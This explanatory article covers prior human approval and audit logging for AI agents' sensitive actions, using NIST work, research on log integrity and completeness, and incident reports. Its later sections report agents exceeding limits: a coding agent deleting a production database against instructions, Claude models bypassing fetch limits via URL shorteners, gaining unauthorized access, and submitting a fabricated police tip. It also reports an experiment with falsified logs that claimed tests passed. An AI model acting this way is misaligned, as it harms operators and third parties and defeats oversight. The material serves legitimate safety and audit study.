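# Human Approval Before the Act and Logging After It for Sensitive Actions by AI Agents

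## What is the difference between logging an AI agent's action and approving it beforehand?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier, but someone still has to send it. An agent with access to a company's email, accounts and files can send the reply, pay the supplier's invoice and delete the old contract. Much of this work is harmless or easy to correct, but some is not, such as paying the wrong account or emailing a customer list outside the company. Sensitive actions are those whose possible harm is large enough that an organisation sets special conditions for them.

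An audit log is a record of events kept so that others can later establish what happened. Prior approval is a decision by an identified person, made before an action runs, that it may run. People easily confuse the two because an approval usually leaves a log entry and many logs have a field for approvals. But a log entry is evidence of an event, such as a person approving an action they could have refused.

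### From proposal to record

The model inside an agent produces text and cannot make a payment by itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Definitive Catch-Up Guide to Agentic AI Authentication* describes how the agent's software turns that text into action. The software's prompt includes a format the model can use to request a given service. When the model answers in that format, the software treats the answer as a request to act, carries it out and sends the result back to the model. Each such request from an agent to another program, such as "send this email" or "run this command", is a tool call.

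A tool call is usually one step in a longer loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents that take in instructions, gather more context, process the results, perhaps act, and return a response. The software may go back to the model several times during this loop. One instruction from a person, such as "clear this month's invoices", can therefore lead to dozens of tool calls that no person typed.

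Take an invented example. A manufacturer's agent handles supplier invoices, and one for $40,000 comes in. The payment passes through four steps:

1. Proposal: the model returns a tool call to pay $40,000 to the account ending 4471, against invoice 2291. No money has moved yet.
2. Check: a program or a person compares the proposal with what the firm allows, and can stop it.
3. Execution: the payment system moves the money.
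4. Record: one or more systems write down what happened.

The account and the amount are the effect-setting arguments, the details that determine what an action does. With a different account number, the same tool call could pay a thief.

Prior approval belongs at the check between the agent's proposal and the payment. Logging can happen at every step, and a careful system will record the proposal, the outcome of the check and the result of the payment, with the time of each. The entry an auditor most wants, that the money went out, can only be recorded after the payment.

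Permissions are also checked before an action runs, so they are easy to mistake for approvals. A permission sets what an agent may do at all. For example, one agent may create payments while another may only read invoices. A permission is an authorization grant when a system outside the agent's control issues it and it can be checked before the action runs.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example from scientific computing, a platform where scientists use coding agents to run jobs on shared machines. Each session starts with a fresh token, a sort of digital pass, tied to the scientist's identity. Every job carries that identity, whether the scientist or an agent submitted it, so the facility can attribute the job to a user and limit it to that user's privileges. The token doesn't show that the scientist wanted that particular job, and the platform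 has separate approval controls for actions that change something. The invoice agent needs the same separation, because permission to pay invoices doesn't show that anyone decided to pay a particular one.

### One invoice, four records

Six months later an auditor asks who decided to pay the $40,000. The answer depends on what the firm kept.

In the first case, the only record is a line in the payment log with a time, an amount and an account. In the second, the agent's own log also shows that a user clicked "approve". In the third, a separate approvals system records that Ruth Adler, the finance manager, approved $40,000 to the account ending 4471 at 13:40, before the payment left at 14:02. That record is independent because neither the agent nor the team that runs it can write to the system. In the fourth, nobody looked at the invoice because it met the terms of a rule that lets the agent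 pay listed suppliers up to $50,000.

| What the firm has | Who decided | When | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log line only | Unknown; the line names whichever account the agent used | Unknown; the line gives the time of payment | Unknown; the line gives the payment as it ran |
| "User clicked approve" in the agent's own log | A user, if the entry is true | The time the agent entered | Unknown, unless the log also holds what the user saw |
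| A separate system's record of a named approval | Ruth Adler | 13:40, before the payment | $40,000 to the account ending 4471 |
| A rule that let the payment through | Nobody, for this payment; perhaps someone, for the rule | When someone set the rule, if the firm kept that date | A class of payments |

The log line can be misleading. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 27, 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly hand their own credentials to agents, and warn that this leaves gaps in accountability, particularly in fields such as financial transactions. If the invoice agent logged in with Adler's password, the line will carry Adler's name, even though Adler may have been away at the time. A clean log also doesn't rule out an attack. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reports on government guidance that describes compromised agents with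 excessive permissions approving payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

The problem with the agent's own entry is that the software whose conduct is in question wrote it. A programming error could produce the words "user clicked approve", and so could an attacker's instruction hidden in the text of the invoice. An agent that runs on Adler's computer, under Adler's account, could perhaps even click the button itself. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents with local account access can impersonate the user, which undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever did something cannot credibly deny it later. Most entries of this kind may well be true, but the auditor cannot identify the false ones from that log alone.

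Even a real click doesn't show what Adler saw. "Pay invoice 2291?" and "Pay $40,000 to the account ending 4471?" are different questions if somebody has swapped the supplier's bank details. The separate record settles this by storing the arguments that determine the action's effect, here the amount and the account, alongside the name. If the money had gone to an account ending 9023, the record would show that Adler had not approved that payment. Making such a record hard to forge is a separate technical problem.

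The separate record doesn't show whether Adler read the invoice. A person who has watched an agent get thirty payments right may approve the next without looking. This tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it is called automation bias. It makes approval a weaker safeguard, even though the record of the approval remains accurate.

### Preventing harm, reconstructing events, making someone answerable

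A firm might want any of these records for three different purposes, and a control that serves one can be useless for another.

To prevent harm, a person or a program must intervene before the payment runs, for example by refusing unknown bank accounts. A log helps only indirectly. It may reveal a mistake before the agent repeats it on the next forty invoices, or in time to recall the money. Recalling the money depends on the payment being a reversible action, one whose effects the firm can fully undo at acceptable cost once it discovers them.

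Logs are meant for reconstructing what happened, and an approval record is a poor substitute for them. Adler's decision at 13:40 doesn't prove that the payment went out, or that it went out only once. The auditor needs entries from the systems that did the work, though it takes some care to establish what those entries can and cannot prove.

Answerability requires that a named person made the decision and was free to refuse. A rule that blocks payments to unlisted accounts may prevent a lot of fraud but leave nobody answerable for any single payment. Adler, who approved forty invoices in four minutes, is answerable for all of them, even though those approvals may not have prevented anything.

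In their plan for NIST, Booth and colleagues also list authorization, which enforces decisions about access, separately from logging, which gives visibility into actions and outcomes. Delegation is another item, which covers linking specific users to agents to maintain accountability. An organisation that buys a product for one of these jobs may not get the others.

The same distinctions explain why a log can record an earlier approval, but adding an approval to the log afterward doesn't mean anyone approved the action beforehand. Suppose the firm finds the bare log line and Adler adds the note "Approved, R.A." The note may be honest, and Adler may have the authority to accept the payment on the firm's behalf after the event. But at 14:02 nobody had decided whether to approve the payment, and a later entry cannot give Adler back the chance to stop it.

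An approval with no log has the opposite weakness. If Adler reads the invoice on a colleague's screen and says "fine, pay it", he has approved the payment beforehand, possibly with more attention than he would have given a click. But six months later, the firm's only evidence of the approval is two people's memories. To show later that a person approved the payment beforehand, the firm needs the decision itself, a record of it made at the time, and a record of the payment to match it against.

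### One action, a class of actions, or a rule

Adler's approval of invoice 2291 is a per-action approval, in which one person approves one tool call with one set of effect-setting arguments. This kind of approval gives the auditor the clearest answer but requires the most attention.

Asking for approval too often causes what NIST calls consent fatigue, which it compares with a known attack on login systems. An attacker floods a victim's phone with requests to confirm a login until the victim blindly accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for access similarly trains its user to click "allow" so that the work can go on. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that thoughtless approvals undermine the accountability that the requests were meant to provide. A second risk is that an agent that can ask its user for further input can also ask for a password. With the password it can act as the user, and the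 firm's log will again name the user instead of the agent.

A firm can cut the number of requests with a standing approval, in which a person approves a batch or class of actions in advance, within stated limits. For example, Adler might approve all payments to twelve named suppliers, up to $50,000 each, until the end of March. The post mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one remedy that model providers are working on. Such a plan would be a standing approval if it stated what the agent was allowed to do and an identified person accepted it before the agent started.

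An approval rule lets an action proceed without a person deciding on that action. It may be a simple limit in a settings file or another AI model that judges each request. A rule can carry out a standing approval, but the payment alone doesn't show whether there was one, because either way the invoice is paid without anyone being asked. If Adler set the $50,000 limit for those suppliers and that period, the auditor can trace the payment to a person's decision about that class of payments. If the limit came with the software and nobody in finance ever looked at it, the payment complied with a rule but nobody approved it. People disagree about whether a rule can ever substitute for a person's decision. In the invoice case, at least, the firm should be able to say whether someone approved the limit.

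A firm can set a sensitivity threshold in advance, require prior approval only for actions above it, and leave the rest to rules and logs. The threshold should depend on how much harm an action can do and how much of that harm the firm could undo.

### The question at NIST

A concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published on February 5, 2026 by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), put the link between an agent's action and a person's decision on an official agenda. Under auditing and non-repudiation, the paper lists two questions: how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to ensure non-repudiation for those actions and "binding back to human authorization".

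Tamper-proofing protects a log entry after it is written, but it doesn't show that the entry is true. If the invoice agent had written "user clicked approve" into a log that nobody could alter, the firm would have a permanent copy of the agent's unsupported claim.

The planned project covers less than the questions do. It focuses on agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they access, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It is intended to produce a practice guide, with example systems built in the centre's laboratories.

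Comments on the concept paper closed on April 2. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference talk. The August post on shared credentials and consent fatigue drew its topics from those comments. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, a subject on the concept paper's list of relevant guidance. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026), followed on October 27.

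The practice guide is still some way from publication. Galluzzo's talk, scheduled for November 10, described the project as "planned". In mid-November, NCCoE's project page listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page was titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper had "AI". By then, the centre had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and had replaced the fixed comment period with rolling feedback.

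At the Internet Engineering Task Force's IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco, one session dealt with how agents use delegated authority and how others can trace what they did. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, found much of the discussion familiar because internet standards communities have worked on authorization, delegation and accountability for decades. Flanagan writes that agents now raise the unresolved problems again, at greater speed and scale.

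## What can a log prove about what an agent did?

How much a log can prove depends on the claim. One reliable entry may be enough to show that the agent sent a particular email. It is much harder to show that a person approves every external email, because that claim also covers any emails that were never logged.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work out what an auditor would need in order to check a claim like that. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

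- the policy the agent has to follow, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague for an auditor to test against any record. The claim about external email is also too vague, because it names no policy version, period, record or writer. The EU's logging duty for high-risk AI systems doesn't specify which records settle a given claim. Deciding in advance which records will do so follows ordinary auditing practice, where an accountant taking on an engagement first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. It also stops a firm from choosing, after the fact, whichever records make it look best.

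An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every covered action met the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and all of those actions complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, even if it is well written, and the auditor names the missing record.

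### One claim about email, five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent reads the documents in one client matter, summarizes them and emails them out. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this statement is that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm in March 2026, that email met policy P-7, version 3.

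P-7 requires each of these emails to fall within an authorization grant that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts a standing approval, since one grant may list several documents for one recipient. Both differences might surprise a client who had read only the original.

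The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants it issues, and a mail gateway logs every external email it delivers. The agent's team controls only the agent's log.

An auditor who has only the agent's configuration (State A) can see that it includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, even though the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

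The auditor then obtains records for two emails, tx-19 (State B) and tx-23 (State C).

| Record | tx-19 | tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Names no grant, but has a confirmation from the agent's chat interface under the account user:alvarez |
| Authorization server's log | user:alvarez approved g-5531 at 10:02:11, for this recipient and this file | No grant covers the email |
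| Mail gateway's log | Delivered at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and file | Delivered to press@example.net, with the same file as in the agent's log |

Email tx-19 passes because Alvarez's account approved the grant before the email left, and three separately written records agree on where it went and what was attached. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

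Email tx-23 fails because the agent's own interface wrote the apparent approval in the email's log entry, and P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server. A current draft internet standard likewise does not treat such local confirmations as authorization by themselves. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, then no one did, and this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Alvarez may really have clicked, and may have wanted the press to have the document, so the auditor can conclude only that the email went out without the approval P-7 requires.

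The agent's log also shows no grant for email tx-31 (State D). The entry lacks the identifier an auditor would need to match it with other systems' records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed. Zhao and colleagues treat the email as undecidable and say that reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor instead reports the lost log as a failure of record-keeping. The two emails without a grant in the agent's log get different verdicts only because the server's log survived for one of them.

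In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes every tampering check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it, such as a gateway entry that identifies the sending program.

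Zhao and colleagues say that their case measures nothing, and they have not tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations among complete records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often the method gives the right verdict, including "undecidable" when that is correct.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. If it had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log, the log would be identical. The log alone therefore cannot prove that every email the agent sent in March had a valid grant.

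An auditor who reads only that log, however skilled, has to give the same verdict for both histories because the log doesn't distinguish them. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict, which Zhao and colleagues call sound, can therefore only return "undecidable".

The proof assumes that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their records but never invent any, and that the independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them. Real software can invent entries, so the first assumption is generous to the agent's team. Allowing for invented entries would not make the agent's log better support for a claim, because it would only add to the histories that could have produced the log. It would, however, weaken any contradiction that rested on the agent's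 log alone.

Disproving a claim is much easier than supporting it. One unapproved email and a complete grant log are enough to contradict the claim about March. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any violating email. Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this requirement.

The coverage condition concerns unrecorded actions. If the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". The usual remedy is an independent record that every relevant action has to reach, such as the gateway's log. The auditor checks this log and the agent's log against each other. An email recorded only by the gateway points to an omission from the agent's log, and one recorded only by the agent may never have been sent.

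The authorization condition requires evidence that ties a person's approval to the arguments that determine the action's effect. Suppose the server had recorded that Alvarez approved an email to outside counsel but not which file. Alvarez could have approved a harmless summary and the agent could have attached the whole folder, and the records would look the same as if Alvarez had approved the folder. The problem is worse if only the agent recorded the approval, because then there may have been no approval at all.

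The auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if every event has an entry. Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

All three conditions are necessary, but Zhao and colleagues do not show that they are sufficient. A sufficient set would need more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass, because a gateway's log is of little use if the agent can send mail another way.

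### What hash chains and signatures protect

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text that produces the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes this essentially as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

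where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. If someone later changes the amount in entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. An auditor checks the log by recomputing the chain from the start.

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The strength of this evidence depends on who holds the secret key. If the agent's software holds it, a valid signature shows only that the software wrote the entry.

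*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of a log on four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only storage (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash chains, and signatures. Someone who controls an unsigned hash chain can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, and if they also have the signing key, they can do the same to a signed chain. To guard against this, an independent party can keep a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, which a rewritten chain will no longer match.

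Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That seems too strong for entries at the end, unless the auditor knows from another source where the log should stop. The paper is more careful when it describes the verified timeline as "complete relative to the stored log".

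A checkpoint cannot detect that an event was never logged. There is no entry to hash or sign, so every hash and signature in the log is still correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it will receive every event.

### A test with 28 false records

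Zhao and colleagues support this distinction with an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment concerns the harness, the software that runs an agent, passes its tool calls to other programs and usually writes its log. Dai and colleagues took aider, a program for AI-assisted coding, added a hash chain over its record and made it falsify that record while it worked. Aider left the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a paragraph with the invented claim that every test had passed.

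The hash chain passed verification on all 28 runs. Dai and colleagues had also kept a ledger, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They checked the ledger and the harness's record for entries that were in one but not the other, and found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications. They found no discrepancies when they ran the same comparison on 28 honest records from the same program.

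The chain scored zero, as expected, because it protects whatever the program writes, true or false. The outside ledger's score is more informative, but Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs with a different company's model. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records, and the check for invented text flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. On an earlier set of records in five formats, the ledger exposed 109 of 115 altered records. The false-alarm rate on that set is less certain, because the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions they had named beforehand, and one after they added more.

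They also gave the rules to an AI model and asked it to get around them. It found one way, which was to copy a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 such attempts passed the check. After a one-line fix, the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. Given only the harness's record, the best of three AI models detected 49% of altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. A panel of people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Most firms seem to have no better evidence to rely on, since none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

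These were coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and the ledger contains no approvals. In the earlier invoice example, a ledger like this might show that the agent requested the $40,000 payment, but it could not show that Adler approved it.

### Gaps that nobody intended

Logs also lose entries when nobody is cheating. Dai and colleagues tested an unmodified version of SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, and found that in 19 of 28 runs its records lacked tool calls the model had made. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. An auditor reading the record would not see everything the agent had tried to do, or any sign that something was missing.

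A log can also lose records when several programs write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a shared log silently lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing simultaneously and 31.32% with eight.

Shaw studied what happens when computers crash, and uses a refund as an example. An agent asks to refund $450, the control system allows it, and the agent issues the refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. After a restart, the chain still verifies because losing the last entries only shortened it, but an auditor can find no record of who or what allowed the refund.

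To measure the risk, Shaw tested a service that decides whether each tool call may run. The service saves each decision to the log before returning it, and returns no decision if the save fails. Across 70 runs, with 13 kinds of deliberately caused fault and 155,946 requests, every decision the service returned was in the log. For comparison, Shaw changed one database setting so the database reported entries as saved before they were safely on disk. Crashes then erased the log entries for seven decisions the service had already returned, at least one in each of five runs, and every chain still passed verification.

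A firm can therefore close this gap by refusing to act until the record is safe. This slows the service, which managed a median of about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation. Someone also has to choose this behaviour, because by default the product lets a tool call go ahead when no decision arrives and leaves a marker recording that it did. All of Shaw's measurements come from one product on one laptop, so the rates may not carry over to other systems.

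Writing the record first creates a smaller, opposite problem. An entry marked "allowed" is evidence of a decision, but the action may never have run. In Shaw's runs, the service logged a decision for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the requesting program's two-second deadline.

### Finding a second writer

In the email case, the independent records come from systems the firm already has, but an agent that works across many outside services may have no single gateway that handles all its requests. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. In the invoice example, the bank would issue a receipt for the payment it received, and neither the agent nor the firm's staff could forge it.

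Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that services have little reason to issue receipts at present. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems of several agents, has independent monitors number the entries on each channel they watch, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This reveals some omissions, but it does not help with a channel that nobody monitors.

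A log's second writer also needs to be outside the control of the people under audit. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, because whoever ran the ledger could have rewritten it. The exact match they found is strong evidence of what the agent and the model sent each other, though a provider's copy would not show what the agent then did to a company's files.

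### What an entry has to contain

A log can record every event accurately and still not show whether an agent complied with a policy. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, a firm that requires approval for every payment but has no log field for the approver cannot use the log to show that it followed its policy.

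One paper lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context is easy to overlook. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the first version, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version, which is sent. The log omits the block, the change and the approval, so an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the block.

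Keeping records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call before it ran and writing a signed, chained record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They measured this on their own tool and have not fully audited a working system. They also propose an "Auditability Card", where developers would state what the system records and what happens when logs go missing.

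Ojewale and colleagues add that human decisions should have their own log entries. Their design records approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements of compliance, along with who made each decision, why, and what it applies to. The design covers an AI model's training, release and later changes, so the log could show who approved the invoice agent for use but not who approved invoice 2291. The format would suit a standing approval well, since an entry could record who set the agent's $50,000 limit and why. Ojewale and colleagues caution that such a log shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

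Developers' public documents about their agents suggest that recording what agents do gets more attention than controlling it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only 4 made clear whether whoever checked the work was independent. The sample was not representative, and developers may have controls they do not describe. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that a log can serve as evidence when an organisation has to answer for an action, but somebody still has to question the organisation and be able to demand a remedy.

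No field in any of these logs records what the approver understood. Zhao and colleagues say that even a complete set of records cannot establish this or who bears legal responsibility. They also assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. For tx-19, the auditor can therefore establish from the records that Alvarez's account approved a particular file for a particular recipient four seconds before the gateway delivered it, but not whether Alvarez had opened the file.

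## When is review after the action enough, and when does it come too late?

A log helps only if someone reads it in time to act on it. A firm can reasonably rely on that for much of what agents do, and it would lose most of the benefit of having an agent if it had to approve every action beforehand.

Prior approval requires someone's attention for every action, including those that would have gone well. Shi and DiFranzo point out that it interrupts long tasks and can turn automation into a stream of prompts. Suppose an agent updates 1,000 entries a week in a firm's internal product catalogue. At a minute each, approving them all would take a person nearly 17 hours. If a nightly comparison with the suppliers' lists turns up five wrong entries, fixing them at ten minutes each takes 50 minutes. But if one of the five mistakes sent $40,000 to a thief, the loss could far outweigh the time saved.

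A later reviewer also knows things no approver could have known. When Ruth Adler approved the invoice in the earlier example, she could see the amount and the account, but not whether the goods would arrive. Some problems only show up across many actions. Ten payments of $49,000 are each within a $50,000 limit, and only someone who sees them together will ask why they are all just under it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of Claude models using URL shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. A single request to a URL shortener looks ordinary, but a reviewer with the whole record can see that the model had just run into a limit.

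### What later review needs

Later review is adequate only if the records are complete enough to show the action, someone discovers the problem promptly, and a remedy works for whoever was harmed, who may not be the firm. A particular person must also be obliged to check by a deadline and have the power to act on what they find.

How prompt is prompt enough depends on the action. Roughly, later review can prevent lasting harm if

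d + r < w

where d is the time from the action to its discovery, r is the time it takes to stop or reverse the effects, and w is the time until those effects become permanent. If someone reads the log once a week, d can be seven days. That's fine for a catalogue entry that nobody has used yet, but a thief can empty a bank account the same afternoon. If an agent sends a confidential file to a newspaper, w is practically zero and no reviewer is fast enough.

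Developers publish very little about remedies. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents and found recovery from a wrong action clearly visible in only 2, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in only 1. They mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a complete log of the cancellation while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get it corrected.

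### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performed them. One of the pages was about the murder and had a police tip form.

The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website gave no description of a perpetrator (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

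Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the police still received a false statement that looked as if it came from a witness.

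Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days. The police say the company told them on October 7, while a note in Anthropic's report, published on October 9, gives October 8. Philadelphia's police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection, since Anthropic notified the police within nine or ten days of discovering the tip.

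The tip did little damage. It went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, though officials didn't explain why. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal, which seems true of this one. But later review didn't limit the damage. If the tip had reached a detective, he or she could have wasted time on it for ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

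Both Anthropic and the police had good records of the tip. Anthropic could reproduce the text, and the police found the submission once they knew to look, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But the police had no reason to think software had written it, so in practice only Anthropic could have caught the problem. Its review didn't reach this case until late September.

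Review after the action is difficult partly because there are so many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote), and they found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

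Records of the January incident had been on file for about seven months. No group of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so review on this scale depends on other software to select the ones people should read. The first search also shows that a review can be thorough and still miss an incident because nobody thought to include the records that contain it.

Prior approval would probably have stopped the tip if someone had read the text before it went out. But a test that visits random webpages could produce a huge number of approval requests, and it would have been simpler to let the model fill in forms while blocking it from submitting them. The block would have to be in the software around the model, because an instruction alone may not be enough. Fortune reports another case from Anthropic's disclosure in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping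 before submission.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says new tooling blocked every case in the report in the company's tests, which is encouraging, but we don't know how it would do on cases nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a flagged tool call before it runs and alerts a human.

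### A database deleted in nine seconds

By contrast, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found out about its problem almost immediately in April 2026, but it was still too late.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the company's systems for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that held the live database and its backups. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

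According to SC Media, the deletion of PocketOS's production database and backups took a single request, using an access token with much broader permissions than the task needed. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished.

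Reports differ on how much of its data PocketOS got back. At first, the newest backup it could use was three months old, and TechRepublic says the company restored its database from that backup. Railway then recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). SC Media says this took Railway's team an hour, which presumably doesn't include the time before they started. The OECD entry lists "significant data loss", perhaps because it reflects the earlier reports.

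The data was probably all recoverable, but PocketOS didn't know that when it lost the data, and Railway initially seemed unable to restore anything. Nor could restoring the data undo the 30 hours of disruption to PocketOS and its customers. It would be a mistake to treat the deletion as reversible just because the incident ended fairly well.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, but only in its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that when someone deletes a project or volume there, Railway waits 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the user can cancel it during that time. Deletions requested through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to them.

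This changes w from zero to two days. A firm that checks deletions every day could now reasonably rely on later review for the same command, but a firm that reads its logs on Mondays could not. A delay like this often takes less work than prior approval because nobody has to do anything when the agent is right. It only works for effects that someone can hold back. For example, a mail server can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, but can't retrieve it after a stranger has read it.

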